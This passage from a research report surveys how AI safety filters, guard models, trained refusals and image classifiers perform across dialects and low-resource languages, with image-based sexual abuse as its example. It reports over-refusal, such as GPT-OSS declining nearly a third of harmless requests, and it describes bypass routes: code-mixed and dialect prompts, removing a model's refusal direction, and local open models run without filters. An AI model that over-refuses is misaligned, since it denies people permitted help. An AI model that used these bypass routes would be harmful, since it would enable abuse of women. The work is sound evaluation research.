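The study began with 2,216 harmful image prompts from a benchmark covering 14 categories of harm and 2,400 harmless prompts adapted from photo captions. GPT-5.4, a language model, rewrote each one in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. Each was paired with a standard American English prompt for the same picture, so any difference in how a filter classified the two was due to the wording. To check that the rewriting had not changed the meaning, another model translated every dialect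 prompt back, and the scores for toxicity and content barely changed.

The three text filters were the small open classifier NSFW-T, the concept-matching filter LatentGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. Each pair of figures below is a filter's true positive rate followed by its false positive rate.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% / 15.6% | 37.3% / 3.8% | 30.0% / 0.2% |
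| African American | 88.1% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 8.1% | 26.9% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 76.1% / 43.8% | 45.2% / 2.8% | 28.2% / 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% / 21.3% | 41.9% / 8.6% | 28.5% / 0.3% |
| Indian | 69.4% / 15.7% | 34.6% / 1.3% | 29.8% / 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% / 8.0% | 41.7% / 6.5% | 25.4% / 0.2% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same prompts in standard English. LatentGuard differed mainly in catching more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, even though the extra prompts it caught were harmful. But the filter was reacting to the style of the prompt, so it could not be relied on to catch more harmful prompts. OpenAI's service caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in every dialect. Indian English hardly changed any filter's results, so filters do not always treat dialect prompts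 worse.

OpenAI's service caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English, and its worst dialect result was 4.6 points lower. For a woman whose photograph someone wants to misuse, the low detection rate in standard English does far more harm than the gap between dialects. The service also flagged almost no harmless prompts, which suggests that its threshold favours avoiding false alarms.

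OpenAI's image products rely on other checks, so the 30% does not measure how often they stop harmful requests. The moderation service can also examine images, but Kim and colleagues gave it only text. The benchmark may include harms outside the service's categories. GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite some prompts, and the researchers dropped any prompt that it did not translate into all five dialects. That may have removed some of the most explicit prompts, which should be the easiest to catch.

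Kim and colleagues tested whether filters struggle with any text that looks unfamiliar. They added random typing errors to the standard English prompts until each prompt was as far from the original as its dialect version, as measured by the model that encodes prompts for the image generator. The typing errors hardly changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, while Chicano English raised the rate by 28 points, so that filter was responding to features of the dialect.

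The evidence of a dialect effect is weaker for OpenAI's service once typing errors are controlled for. It caught 4.6 points less in Jamaican English, but typing errors alone reduced what it caught by 2.8 points. That leaves 1.8 points attributable to the dialect itself, and the figure for African American English is 2.0. Both are small, and much of the service's dialect penalty could come from the ordinary difficulty of messy text.

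The researchers also tested the generator itself, an early version of Stable Diffusion with no safeguards. The harmfulness of its pictures barely changed with dialect, so the unequal treatment came from the software that processes text. They then tested the two safeguards that act during generation. PromptGuard, which alters the encoded prompt, produced pictures far from the requested scene for about 20% of harmless requests in standard English and about 50% in Chicano English. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture instead, did this for 1% or fewer in every variety, but it was also much weaker. Depending on the dialect and the image classifier used, 54% to 88% of harmful pictures remained harmful with it switched on, compared with 1% to 15% under PromptGuard. This weakness may be part of the reason it treated dialects so evenly.

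Kim and colleagues also ran a small replication in German and Arabic, using only OpenAI's service. It caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Wrongful flags did not change. The drop for Bavarian was larger than for any English dialect in the test.

The service did slightly better in standard German than in standard English and only a little worse in standard Arabic, which is evidence against a forecast that image filters will work in English and fail elsewhere. But German and Arabic both have plenty of text, and results from one filter in two languages are too limited to support conclusions about Hausa or Tamil. Kim and colleagues found that the dialect gap in a filter they trained themselves came from training data that was almost entirely standard English, a fault that developers can correct.

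A language model, not speakers of the dialects, wrote all of the dialect prompts in the audit. Its imitation may exaggerate some features that a filter reacts to, or leave out others.

### Prompts from Ghana, Nigeria and India

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, collected prompts from people instead. Their team, most of it at Google, worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. They avoided the biggest cities to reach people whom safety testing usually leaves out. Each university recruited up to 200 students, who wrote prompts over 12 weeks, supervised by teaching staff.

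The students first attended workshops on AI safety and discussed local symbols that a model might misuse. They then typed prompts into a website that returned 12 pictures from several image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. When a picture seemed harmful, they submitted it with the prompt, the type of harm, the method they had used and the group it targeted. Supervisors checked the submissions. The result was 26,139 prompt-image pairs from more than 20,500 different prompts.

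For comparison, the team used Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online contest that ran on the same website but was open to anyone. It gathered 3,025 pairs, and an estimated 57% of its participants were in North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. The students in each of the four places used 25 to 55 languages between them, compared with 21 in the contest, even though the English instructions probably encouraged people to use English.

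The contest's form offered a fixed list of harms, and the students often found that none fitted. About 15% of the pairs came with a written comment. The researchers used a language model to group these comments and then coded the groups by hand. They left out Nigeria because so few students there wrote comments.

Many complaints were about religion, such as a picture of someone eating forbidden food in front of a deity. Others were about local law and custom, including pictures of the Indian flag used as a blanket and of a man in Ghana waving with his left hand, which people there consider rude. Students also objected when models replaced their culture with something more familiar. One model replaced regional Indian dishes with burgers and chips. Another drew a white man operating on a sheep when asked for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people.

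Most of these are insults to a community rather than abuse of a particular person, and only a small share of the collection was sexually explicit, so their relevance to image-based abuse is indirect. Safety categories written around nudity and violence do not cover a picture that is dangerous because of who appears together in it, like the fake photo of the 18-year-old beside her boyfriend. A filter cannot learn to catch such pictures if its labellers had no label for them.

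The team also tested whether code-mixing changes a filter's results. They ran the students' mixed-language prompts through two Google text filters, the guard model ShieldGemma and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. They then translated the non-English parts into English and ran the prompts again.

| Verdict on the same prompt | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
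| Unsafe only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe only when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, but missed about 39% of these (2.13% of all prompts) when they mixed languages. Perspective API flagged 20.93% in English and missed about a quarter of these (5.27% of all prompts) in their code-mixed versions. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get past filters that would stop the English version.

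The third row of the table shows that both filters also flagged some prompts only in their mixed form, including a harmless request for a picture of a man holding a rope, with a local word for "rope". There were nearly as many of these as prompts flagged only in English. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English and 4.90% when mixed, and Perspective API flagged 20.93% and 20.63%. Code-mixing therefore had little effect on how many prompts the filters flagged but a considerable effect on which ones. The test did not include an independent judgment of each prompt's wording, so some of the changes may be corrections, and others may come from translation mistakes.

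ShieldGemma also passed 93% of these prompts in both versions, although every one had produced a picture that a student considered harmful. This is not a fair measure of its accuracy, because the workshops encouraged students to write prompts that looked innocent and many of the harms fall outside any filter's policy. It does show that a text filter can do little when the harm appears only in the picture.

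### Claimed coverage and measured performance

Developers often advertise how many languages their guard models cover. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight for Meta's Llama Guard, of which only Hindi and Thai come from outside Europe. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a model for 17 languages, trained on 1.91 million exchanges between users and chatbots, many of them machine-translated from English. The Chinese company Alibaba claims 119 for its Qwen3Guard.

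Training in many languages clearly helps on some tests. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores on RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts in many languages. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. WildGuard, another open guard model, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model, in its stricter setting, scored 91.5 in English, 88.2 in Arabic and 75.2 in Indonesian. Published averages for Qwen3Guard are slightly high because *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses whichever of the model's two settings did better on each benchmark, but the improvement over WildGuard is far too large for that to explain.

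In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues published a harder test. They ran PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on sentences in 11 languages that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults, while others were harmless but looked like hate speech. In the results below, "missed" is the share of hateful sentences that the model passed, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of harmless ones that it marked as unsafe.

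| Language | Qwen3Guard (larger): missed | Qwen3Guard (larger): wrongly flagged | PolyGuard: missed | PolyGuard: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Arabic and Hindi are both among PolyGuard's 17 training languages. PolyGuard missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi, and it wrongly flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. Both models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, because they recognised so little of the text. A company that published only the rate of wrongly flagged sentences could present Hindi speakers as the best treated.

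Changing the threshold would not fix these results. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often a model scores a hateful sentence above a harmless one, where guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The larger Qwen3Guard reached 0.84 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Individual native speakers, judged by a comparable measure, reached 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so people could tell the hateful sentences from the harmless ones.

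The large Qwen3Guard model averaged 0.81 across the nine other languages, compared with 0.65 for the small one. The Arabic score rose by only 0.04 and the Hindi score did not improve, so the larger model widened the gap between languages, at least within this family.

Some gap between the best and worst languages would appear by chance even if a model treated every language equally. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the researchers expected a gap of about 24 points in the rate of missed hate by chance and observed 69. The test is limited because it asked guard models, which are built to screen requests to chatbots, to judge hate speech, and because none of its 11 languages is low-resource. All three researchers are involved with Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and they argue for an approach that its products also use. They ran only openly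 available models and released their code, so others can check the numbers.

Qwen3Guard's two Arabic results, a score of 88 on toxic prompts and 63% of subtle hate missed, probably differ because the toxic prompts are more openly abusive. A request for a fake nude falls somewhere between the two, since it may be polite but usually has to describe the picture the user wants. Neither benchmark measures how well a filter catches such requests in any language.

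*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models could tell when a chatbot's reply broke written rules. The team based the rules on questions from 155 experts in African countries, then used Google Translate to put the rules and conversations into ten African languages. Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell from 63.7 in English to 41.8 in the African languages. PolyGuard's stayed about the same, at 58.3 in English and 60.9 in the African languages, but its English score was already low. Both models judge by fixed categories of harm, which put them at a disadvantage in a test based on written rules.

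The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which does follow rules the developer writes, did much better. It scored 97.3 in English and 78.3 when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language. Translating only the conversation and keeping the rules in English raised the score from 78.3 to 84.9, so a developer without a Hausa policy might do better to use an English one. The larger version dropped from 95.1 to 52.0 when the rules were also in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that its safety training fitted English too closely. Native speakers checked samples in only four of the ten languages, one person for each, so translation errors may explain some of the lost accuracy.

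*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell safe requests from unsafe ones in ten African languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili. Grok 3, a language model, wrote the requests in English, basing them on local situations. Google Translate translated them, and native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the translations. Almost half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1 or lower. About half of the requests were safe, so guessing would have scored about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guard models mostly flagged harmless ones.

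General-purpose language models did considerably better, even though they were not built as filters. Closed commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds, with some exceptions such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. The best open model, which its developers had adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6. With enough exposure to a language, a model can apparently overcome, or at least work around, the tokeniser problems the interviewees described.

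A company that screens image requests with a strong general model, as OpenAI says it does, may therefore protect Hausa speakers better than the record of older classifiers suggests. The test may also overstate how well these models work, because its requests are corrected translations in a single language, whereas the students in Kano often mixed Hausa with English.

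## Refusals trained into AI models

When a prompt filter misses a harmful request, the model behind it may still refuse. This trained refusal is the next obstacle for the man in Kano who writes in Hausa. Most tests of such refusals cover text chatbots. They are relevant to image tools because a chat model often handles the request before an image generator does, and some newer models both read the request and generate the image.

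### How a model learns to refuse

A developer starts with a base model, which learns languages and facts by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. This training does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 207 studies of AI safety and languages, cites tests of the base version of LLaMA-2, a Meta model from 2023. The model gave harmful answers about as often in high-resource languages (77.4%) as in low-resource ones (80.4%).

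The developer then teaches refusal in two stages. In the first, people write example conversations, including some in which a harmful request gets a polite refusal, and the model learns to imitate them. In the second, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers. The main model then answers many requests, and training adjusts it towards the kinds of answer that score highly. If the reward model reliably scores a refusal above instructions for stalking someone, the main model will refuse such requests more often.

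Both stages depend on people who can write and judge answers in a given language, and developers have done most of this work in English. Before Meta's safety training, LLaMA-2 gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in high-resource and low-resource languages. The training cut that rate by more than half in high-resource languages, to 35.6%, but by less than a third in low-resource ones, to 57.0%.

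Lucas and colleagues trace the gap mainly to the reward model. Its accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would achieve 50%. They report 63–66% accuracy in high-resource languages and 49–50% in low-resource ones. A reward model that guesses in Hausa will score the harmful answer above the refusal about half the time, so training won't consistently push the main model towards either.

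### Why English refusals may carry over

A multilingual model uses much of the same internal processing for all its languages, so a behavior learned in English could work in Hausa without any Hausa training.

A model represents the text of a request as long lists of numbers. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in this space, meaning one particular pattern of change in the numbers. When they removed that pattern, the models they studied stopped refusing. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from one language in which a model had good safety training also controlled refusal in others.

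*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended the test to languages such as Tajik, Bashkir and Belarusian. It found that refusal directions from languages with full or partial safety training worked broadly across languages, while those from languages where the model was badly misaligned did not reliably control refusal anywhere, even in other such languages.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied three open models in 23 languages. In low-resource languages, the models' internal representations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the difference too often failed to trigger a refusal. If so, the problem should be easier to fix, since connecting an existing signal to existing refusal behaviour should be easier than teaching a model both. However, all three models were small by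 current standards, and larger ones may work differently. This approach also wouldn't help a model that cannot understand a language at all, because it would have no such signal to connect.

### The 1% and 35% figures

*All Languages Matter* (2023) found that four widely used models were all less safe in other languages than in English. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Language Barrier* that unsafe answers were much more common in lower-resource languages.

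Lucas and colleagues write in the abstract of their review that harmful output rises "from 1% in English to 35%" in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. These figures come from a single study by Shen and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in 19 languages, though people are likely to quote them as a 2026 finding based on 207 studies. GPT-4's rates were 32% in Hausa, 38% in Igbo, 34% in Javanese and 28% in Kamba, a language of Kenya. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since.

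The review's introduction makes the finding look more recent than it is. It describes GPT-5 producing ethnic slurs and conspiracy theories in Javanese while refusing in English, and cites Shen and colleagues. That paper appeared in January 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it cannot be evidence about GPT-5. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that both reward model figures also come mainly from that paper and need independent replication.

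The other studies in the review could have done little to check them. Only 18 of the 207 studies meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages, and the search covered only English publications, so it may have missed work on these languages published in other languages.

GPT-4 also followed instructions only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with nearly always in English. If the irrelevant answers were all harmless, about 44% of the others were harmful, so the 35% figure would understate how often GPT-4 complied when it understood the request.

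Lucas and colleagues conclude that safety training added after the base model is finished cannot make up for missing text in the original training data. Their experiment supports this only weakly. They tested 20 safety classifiers on harmful content in 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Further training on dialect examples reduced the gap to 0.2 points or less, with accuracy of 97.4%. Lucas and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference of about six points in missed harmful content for six dialect communities, but the near-elimination of the average gap is hard to reconcile with their claim that training at that stage is structurally ineffective. Dialects of English also share far more text than English and Hausa do, so the result is weak evidence about Hausa either way.

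### Newer models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) published the broadest recent test in October, in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They had a language model remove the harmful words from 200 harmful English requests in a standard benchmark, translate the resulting templates, and fill the gaps in the target language. This let them cover 60 languages. They also filled the templates with harmless words to see how often models refused reasonable requests. Another language model judged the answers.

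| Open model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers after translation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

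Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has almost no gap left on this test and refused few harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS was just as hard to misuse but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. The true share is probably lower, because native speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful answers to none of the 200 English requests but to almost 14% of the translated ones. A developer testing only in English would have found it as safe as GPT-OSS. Llama, by contrast, gave more than twice as many harmful answers in English as after translation. On a second set of 500 requests, translation made Olmo, Gemma and the two older Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as likely to give a harmful answer, so Gemma's good result in the table depends on the requests used.

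An average over 60 languages hides the worst results, and Neuwinger and colleagues say that general ability and English safety training help less in very low-resource languages. Their judge was the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which lost much of its accuracy in the UbuntuGuard tests when the rules were in an African language. Two judges from another model family gave the same general pattern on a smaller sample. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found an even wider spread among open models. The rate of unsafe answers, averaged over the paper's low-resource languages, ranged from 1.2% for the best model to 37.2% for the worst.

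Government AI safety institutes and related offices ran a smaller test with human graders, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Kiswahili and Telugu. Graders accepted an answer if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result on both models. The models protected private information less well in English than in the other languages, with English about 8% behind the best of them on one model and 14% on the other.

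Deliberate attempts to trick the models produced worse results. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, graders accepted only about half of the answers from at least one model. The two models' acceptance rates differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so the choice of model could matter more to a Kiswahili speaker than the difference between Kiswahili and English.

In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful information. Human graders caught this failure, but the automated grader often rated the whole answer as acceptable. It disagreed with the human graders on 15% of answers in Telugu and 19% in Japanese.

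The choice of grader affected results for African languages too. Using a standard automated grader, Azime and colleagues found that models rarely refused unsafe requests in most of the ten languages they tested, and refused more often when the same requests were in English. Amharic and Kiswahili were among the few partial exceptions. When the researchers used a grader they had built themselves, they found more refusals in the African languages. They suggest that part of the difference arose because the standard grader cut off long texts.

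The companies behind the strongest commercial models test refusals in several languages but seldom publish results for each language. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports the results of its multilingual tests by type of harmful content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a text-only chat model, pools results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model handled 99.53% of harmful requests safely in Anthropic's own app and 94.67% through the developer interface without added instructions.

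A pooled failure rate still puts an upper limit on the rate in the worst language. If Anthropic divided its prompts equally among the seven languages and all the failures were in one of them, the failure rate in that language would be only about 3% in the app but 37% through the developer interface. Such an extreme split is unlikely, because Anthropic says that most of the model's shortfall against its predecessor came from questions about illegal drugs. The figures don't cover Hausa, Tamil or Kiswahili.

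Lucas and colleagues also argue that models refuse more harmless requests from speakers of low-resource languages. Newer models appear clearly better in this respect, at least on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused eight questions in Zulu and six in Kiswahili, but only about two in the other seven languages combined. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

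### Safe by accident

*LSR* (2026) reports that leading models refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35–55% in four West African languages. A missing refusal does not always mean a harmful answer, because the model may have misread the request and replied with something useless.

*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates the two. Each prompt pairs a photograph with a short sentence, and the danger becomes clear only from the combination. One prompt asks whether to drink something and shows a picture of bleach. The researchers classed an answer as unsafe if it encouraged or helped with the dangerous act, and as safe by design if the model refused, advised against the act or raised relevant safety concerns. An answer was safe by accident if the model missed the danger, for example by describing the picture or answering a different question.

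Native speakers translated 200 of these prompts into ten languages. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to an average of 7.5% of the prompts in those languages, compared with 3.0% in English. Hindi accounts for most of the difference, with 36.5% unsafe answers, while the other nine languages averaged between 4% and 5%. Of all the non-English answers, 47.8% were safe by accident, compared with 5.0% of the English ones.

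| Language | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Safe by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Chinese | 0.5% | 21.5% | 78.0% |
| Arabic | 3.0% | 82.0% | 15.0% |
| Hindi | 36.5% | 56.0% | 7.5% |

Counting only unsafe answers makes MiniCPM-2.6 look equally safe in English and Arabic, but it recognised the danger in 92% of the English prompts and 15% of the Arabic ones. Among the answers that did not result from misunderstanding, about one in 32 was unsafe in English and one in six in Arabic, though the Arabic figure is rough because it comes from only 36 answers. In Hindi, the model tended to start its answers with "yes", so some of its unsafe answers may also have been misunderstandings.

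OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in any language on the same test. Accidents made up 7.0% of its answers in English and averaged 7.0% in the other languages. The prompts were simple, and Röttger and colleagues think harder ones might have revealed a gap between languages. Both models date from 2024.

Photographs also made a difference in English, where MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with pictures and 2.5% of those that put the same meaning entirely in words. GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% for both versions, so this weakness also varied by model. The weakness matters for nudification, where the request typically combines an ordinary photograph with a short instruction.

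Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, found that two other models that accept pictures were sometimes safe only by accident. Both had learned most of their languages late in training, from translated examples. One of them, PALO, gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of harmful written requests in languages it knew well, such as English and Spanish, but to only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. Better safeguards would have produced more refusals in Bengali and Urdu, but PALO rarely refused in either. Instead, it invented descriptions of the picture, repeated itself or wrote about something else.

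The same thing happened when the harmful words appeared inside the picture. PALO often followed them in English, with unsafe rates of up to 35%, but almost never in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, because it could not read the words in those languages.

Malik and colleagues compared these models with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which was trained on multilingual text and images at every stage. It understood the requests and gave fewer unsafe answers overall, but the order of the languages reversed. English became the safest, with 3% of answers unsafe, compared with 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. Switching from PALO to Qwen3-VL would therefore have raised the unsafe rate from 6% to 16% for Bengali speakers, while sharply lowering it for English speakers.

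PALO and Qwen3-VL differ in much more than their knowledge of Bengali, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that knowledge. Qwen3-VL's refusals also look less impressive than Malik and colleagues suggest. When the harmful words were in the picture, it refused only 4–21% of the time, depending on the pair of languages, and gave unsafe answers 5–16% of the time. Well over half of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and some of those may also have been safe only by accident.

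### Image generators that could read Chinese

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in models that generate images. It compared two recent versions of Stable Diffusion with five multimodal models, all publicly available. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that matches the prompt. The newer multimodal models combine image generation with a language model, which helps them follow long or indirect instructions. The researchers switched off external safety filters so that any differences would come from the models themselves.

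Researchers translated 30 detailed unsafe prompts into Chinese and generated ten pictures from each. An automated classifier labelled every picture as safe or unsafe. It labelled none of the pictures from either version of Stable Diffusion as unsafe, but 18–24% of those from three of the multimodal models.

| Model | Type | Unsafe pictures from Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 0% |
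| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 0% |
| Janus | Multimodal | 18.3% |
| Janus Pro | Multimodal | 19.7% |
| VILA-U | Multimodal | 24.3% |

Stable Diffusion could not interpret Chinese, so it produced garbled or unrelated pictures rather than refusing the prompts. The same prompts in English produced unsafe pictures 28% of the time with the Large model and 20% with the Turbo version.

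Leng and colleagues also tested whether unsafe words caused the damaged pictures by writing a harmless version of each of 50 complicated English prompts. The Large model produced damaged pictures for 80% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, so the cause was the difficulty of the sentences rather than any safety training. No multimodal model exceeded 5.5% on either set. The automated labels counted 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, which made the diffusion models look safer than they were.

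Stable Diffusion's result was zero because these models had learned to follow English prompts. A shortage of digital text does not explain it, since Chinese has an enormous amount. A speaker of any language can get the same accidental protection from a product built for English, and can lose it when the developer changes the model.

Even the multimodal models produced fewer unsafe pictures in Chinese than in English. Janus Pro's rate fell from 61.3% in English to 19.7% in Chinese on the same prompts. Some of the drop may again be due to the model misunderstanding the Chinese prompts, in which case the Chinese figure would rise as the model improved. The study used only written prompts, and it counted violent, hateful and political pictures as unsafe along with sexual ones. It did not test how readily these models would alter a photograph of a real woman or how they would respond to Hausa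 or Tamil.

### Does a better model refuse better?

Together, these tests suggest that risk in a language can rise before it falls. A model that cannot read Hausa makes no fakes from Hausa requests. The next version may read Hausa well enough to follow them, while its refusals still work reliably only in English. Safety training in more languages, or better transfer from English, may then close the gap. A company that had tested only the first model would have results that made Hausa look safe.

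The optimistic case is that this period may be short, or may not occur at all, because general ability also improves refusal. An early hint came in 2023, when *All Languages Matter* found that the chat version of LLaMA-2 was less safe than a rival model, Vicuna, in English but safer in other languages, which the paper attributed to LLaMA-2's stronger underlying model. GPT-4o's perfect score in eleven languages and Qwen3.5's rate of 0.4% across 60 point the same way. Safety training can also transfer between languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues gave weaker models multilingual safety training, refusals improved nearly as much in the languages left out as in those included.

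Lucas and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve the problem, for two reasons. Developers measure safety mostly in English, so they will overestimate progress in other languages, and a reward model that performs at chance gives a larger model nothing to learn from. The first argument still holds, as Olmo's results show. The second is weaker than it was, since several recent models refuse well in dozens of languages, regardless of how well their reward models work. Size alone does not explain their success, though. Apertus-70B gave more harmful answers after translation than Apertus-8B, which is about a ninth of its size.

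Harms specific to one place also limit how well refusals transfer. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the general terms in some requests with local groups, institutions and events. This lowered the overall rate of harmful answers for most models, but less than half of the failures were common to the local and general versions. A model that reads a language well can recognise a request for a nude picture, but it needs local knowledge to recognise the danger in a request to place an 18-year-old woman beside a boyfriend.

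The evidence favours the optimists for plain written requests to the best recent models, in languages with at least a moderate amount of text. There is much less evidence for languages such as Quechua and for messages that mix languages, and least of all for instructions to edit a photograph. A man whose request one system refuses can also try another, so a woman's exposure does not depend only on the best model. The spread among open models, from about 1% to 37% unsafe answers in low-resource languages, may therefore matter more to her than the average. Anyone who runs an open model on his own computer can also leave out the filters around it, and the only remaining safeguard is then whatever refusal the model learned in his language.

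## Checks on the image itself

If the prompt filter misreads the Hausa prompt from the man in Kano and the model does not refuse it, the provider can still check the photograph he uploaded and the picture the generator made from it. Neither image contains any Hausa. This is the best reason to doubt that image generators will repeat the failures of social media moderation in underserved languages. The classifiers that did badly in Arabic and Hindi had to understand words, but a nudity detector that uses only pixels should treat an image the same way whether the request was in Hausa or English.

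That argument holds only if the detector works equally well on everyone's pictures. The detector also does little for a woman whose family would punish her for a picture without nudity.

### How the checks work

A nudity classifier, which developers often call an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, takes a picture and returns a score. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documents one common design. A general vision model called CLIP turns the picture into a long list of numbers, and a small network trained on such lists converts them into a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes another design, which came with Stable Diffusion 1.5. This classifier compares the picture's numbers with those for 17 undisclosed concepts and returns a black image if any of them is too close.

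Nudification usually starts from a photograph of a clothed person, so checking the upload for nudity achieves little, and safeguards depend mainly on checking the finished picture. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* tested several detectors, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, on 36,000 AI-generated pictures built to expose their weaknesses. The detectors missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures. Miss rates on ordinary fakes are probably lower. But *UnsafeBench* (2024) reports that some widely used detectors were trained on real photographs, and detectors for image generators have to judge artificial ones.

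An age classifier estimates whether the person in a picture is a child, so that the provider can apply stricter rules. It is most likely to be wrong about people near the age limit. A 16-year-old girl mistaken for an adult gets weaker protection, while a 20-year-old woman mistaken for a child may be unable to edit her own photographs.

Providers can also forbid some or all edits to photographs of real people. The software must first recognise that the upload shows a real person, which doesn't require understanding any language. If the rule forbids only some edits, the software must also understand a typed request to tell whether it is allowed, unless it checks only the edited image.

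These rules are hard to apply because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A woman's picture looks the same whether she uploaded it herself or a colleague copied it from her profile, so the provider must either block many harmless edits or let some abusive ones through. A rule can also fail because it covers only one way of using a system. In January 2026 X stopped non-paying users from using public replies to request pictures from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Tenbarge's WIRED article *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, people could still make sexualised pictures in the private chatbot and the stand-alone app.

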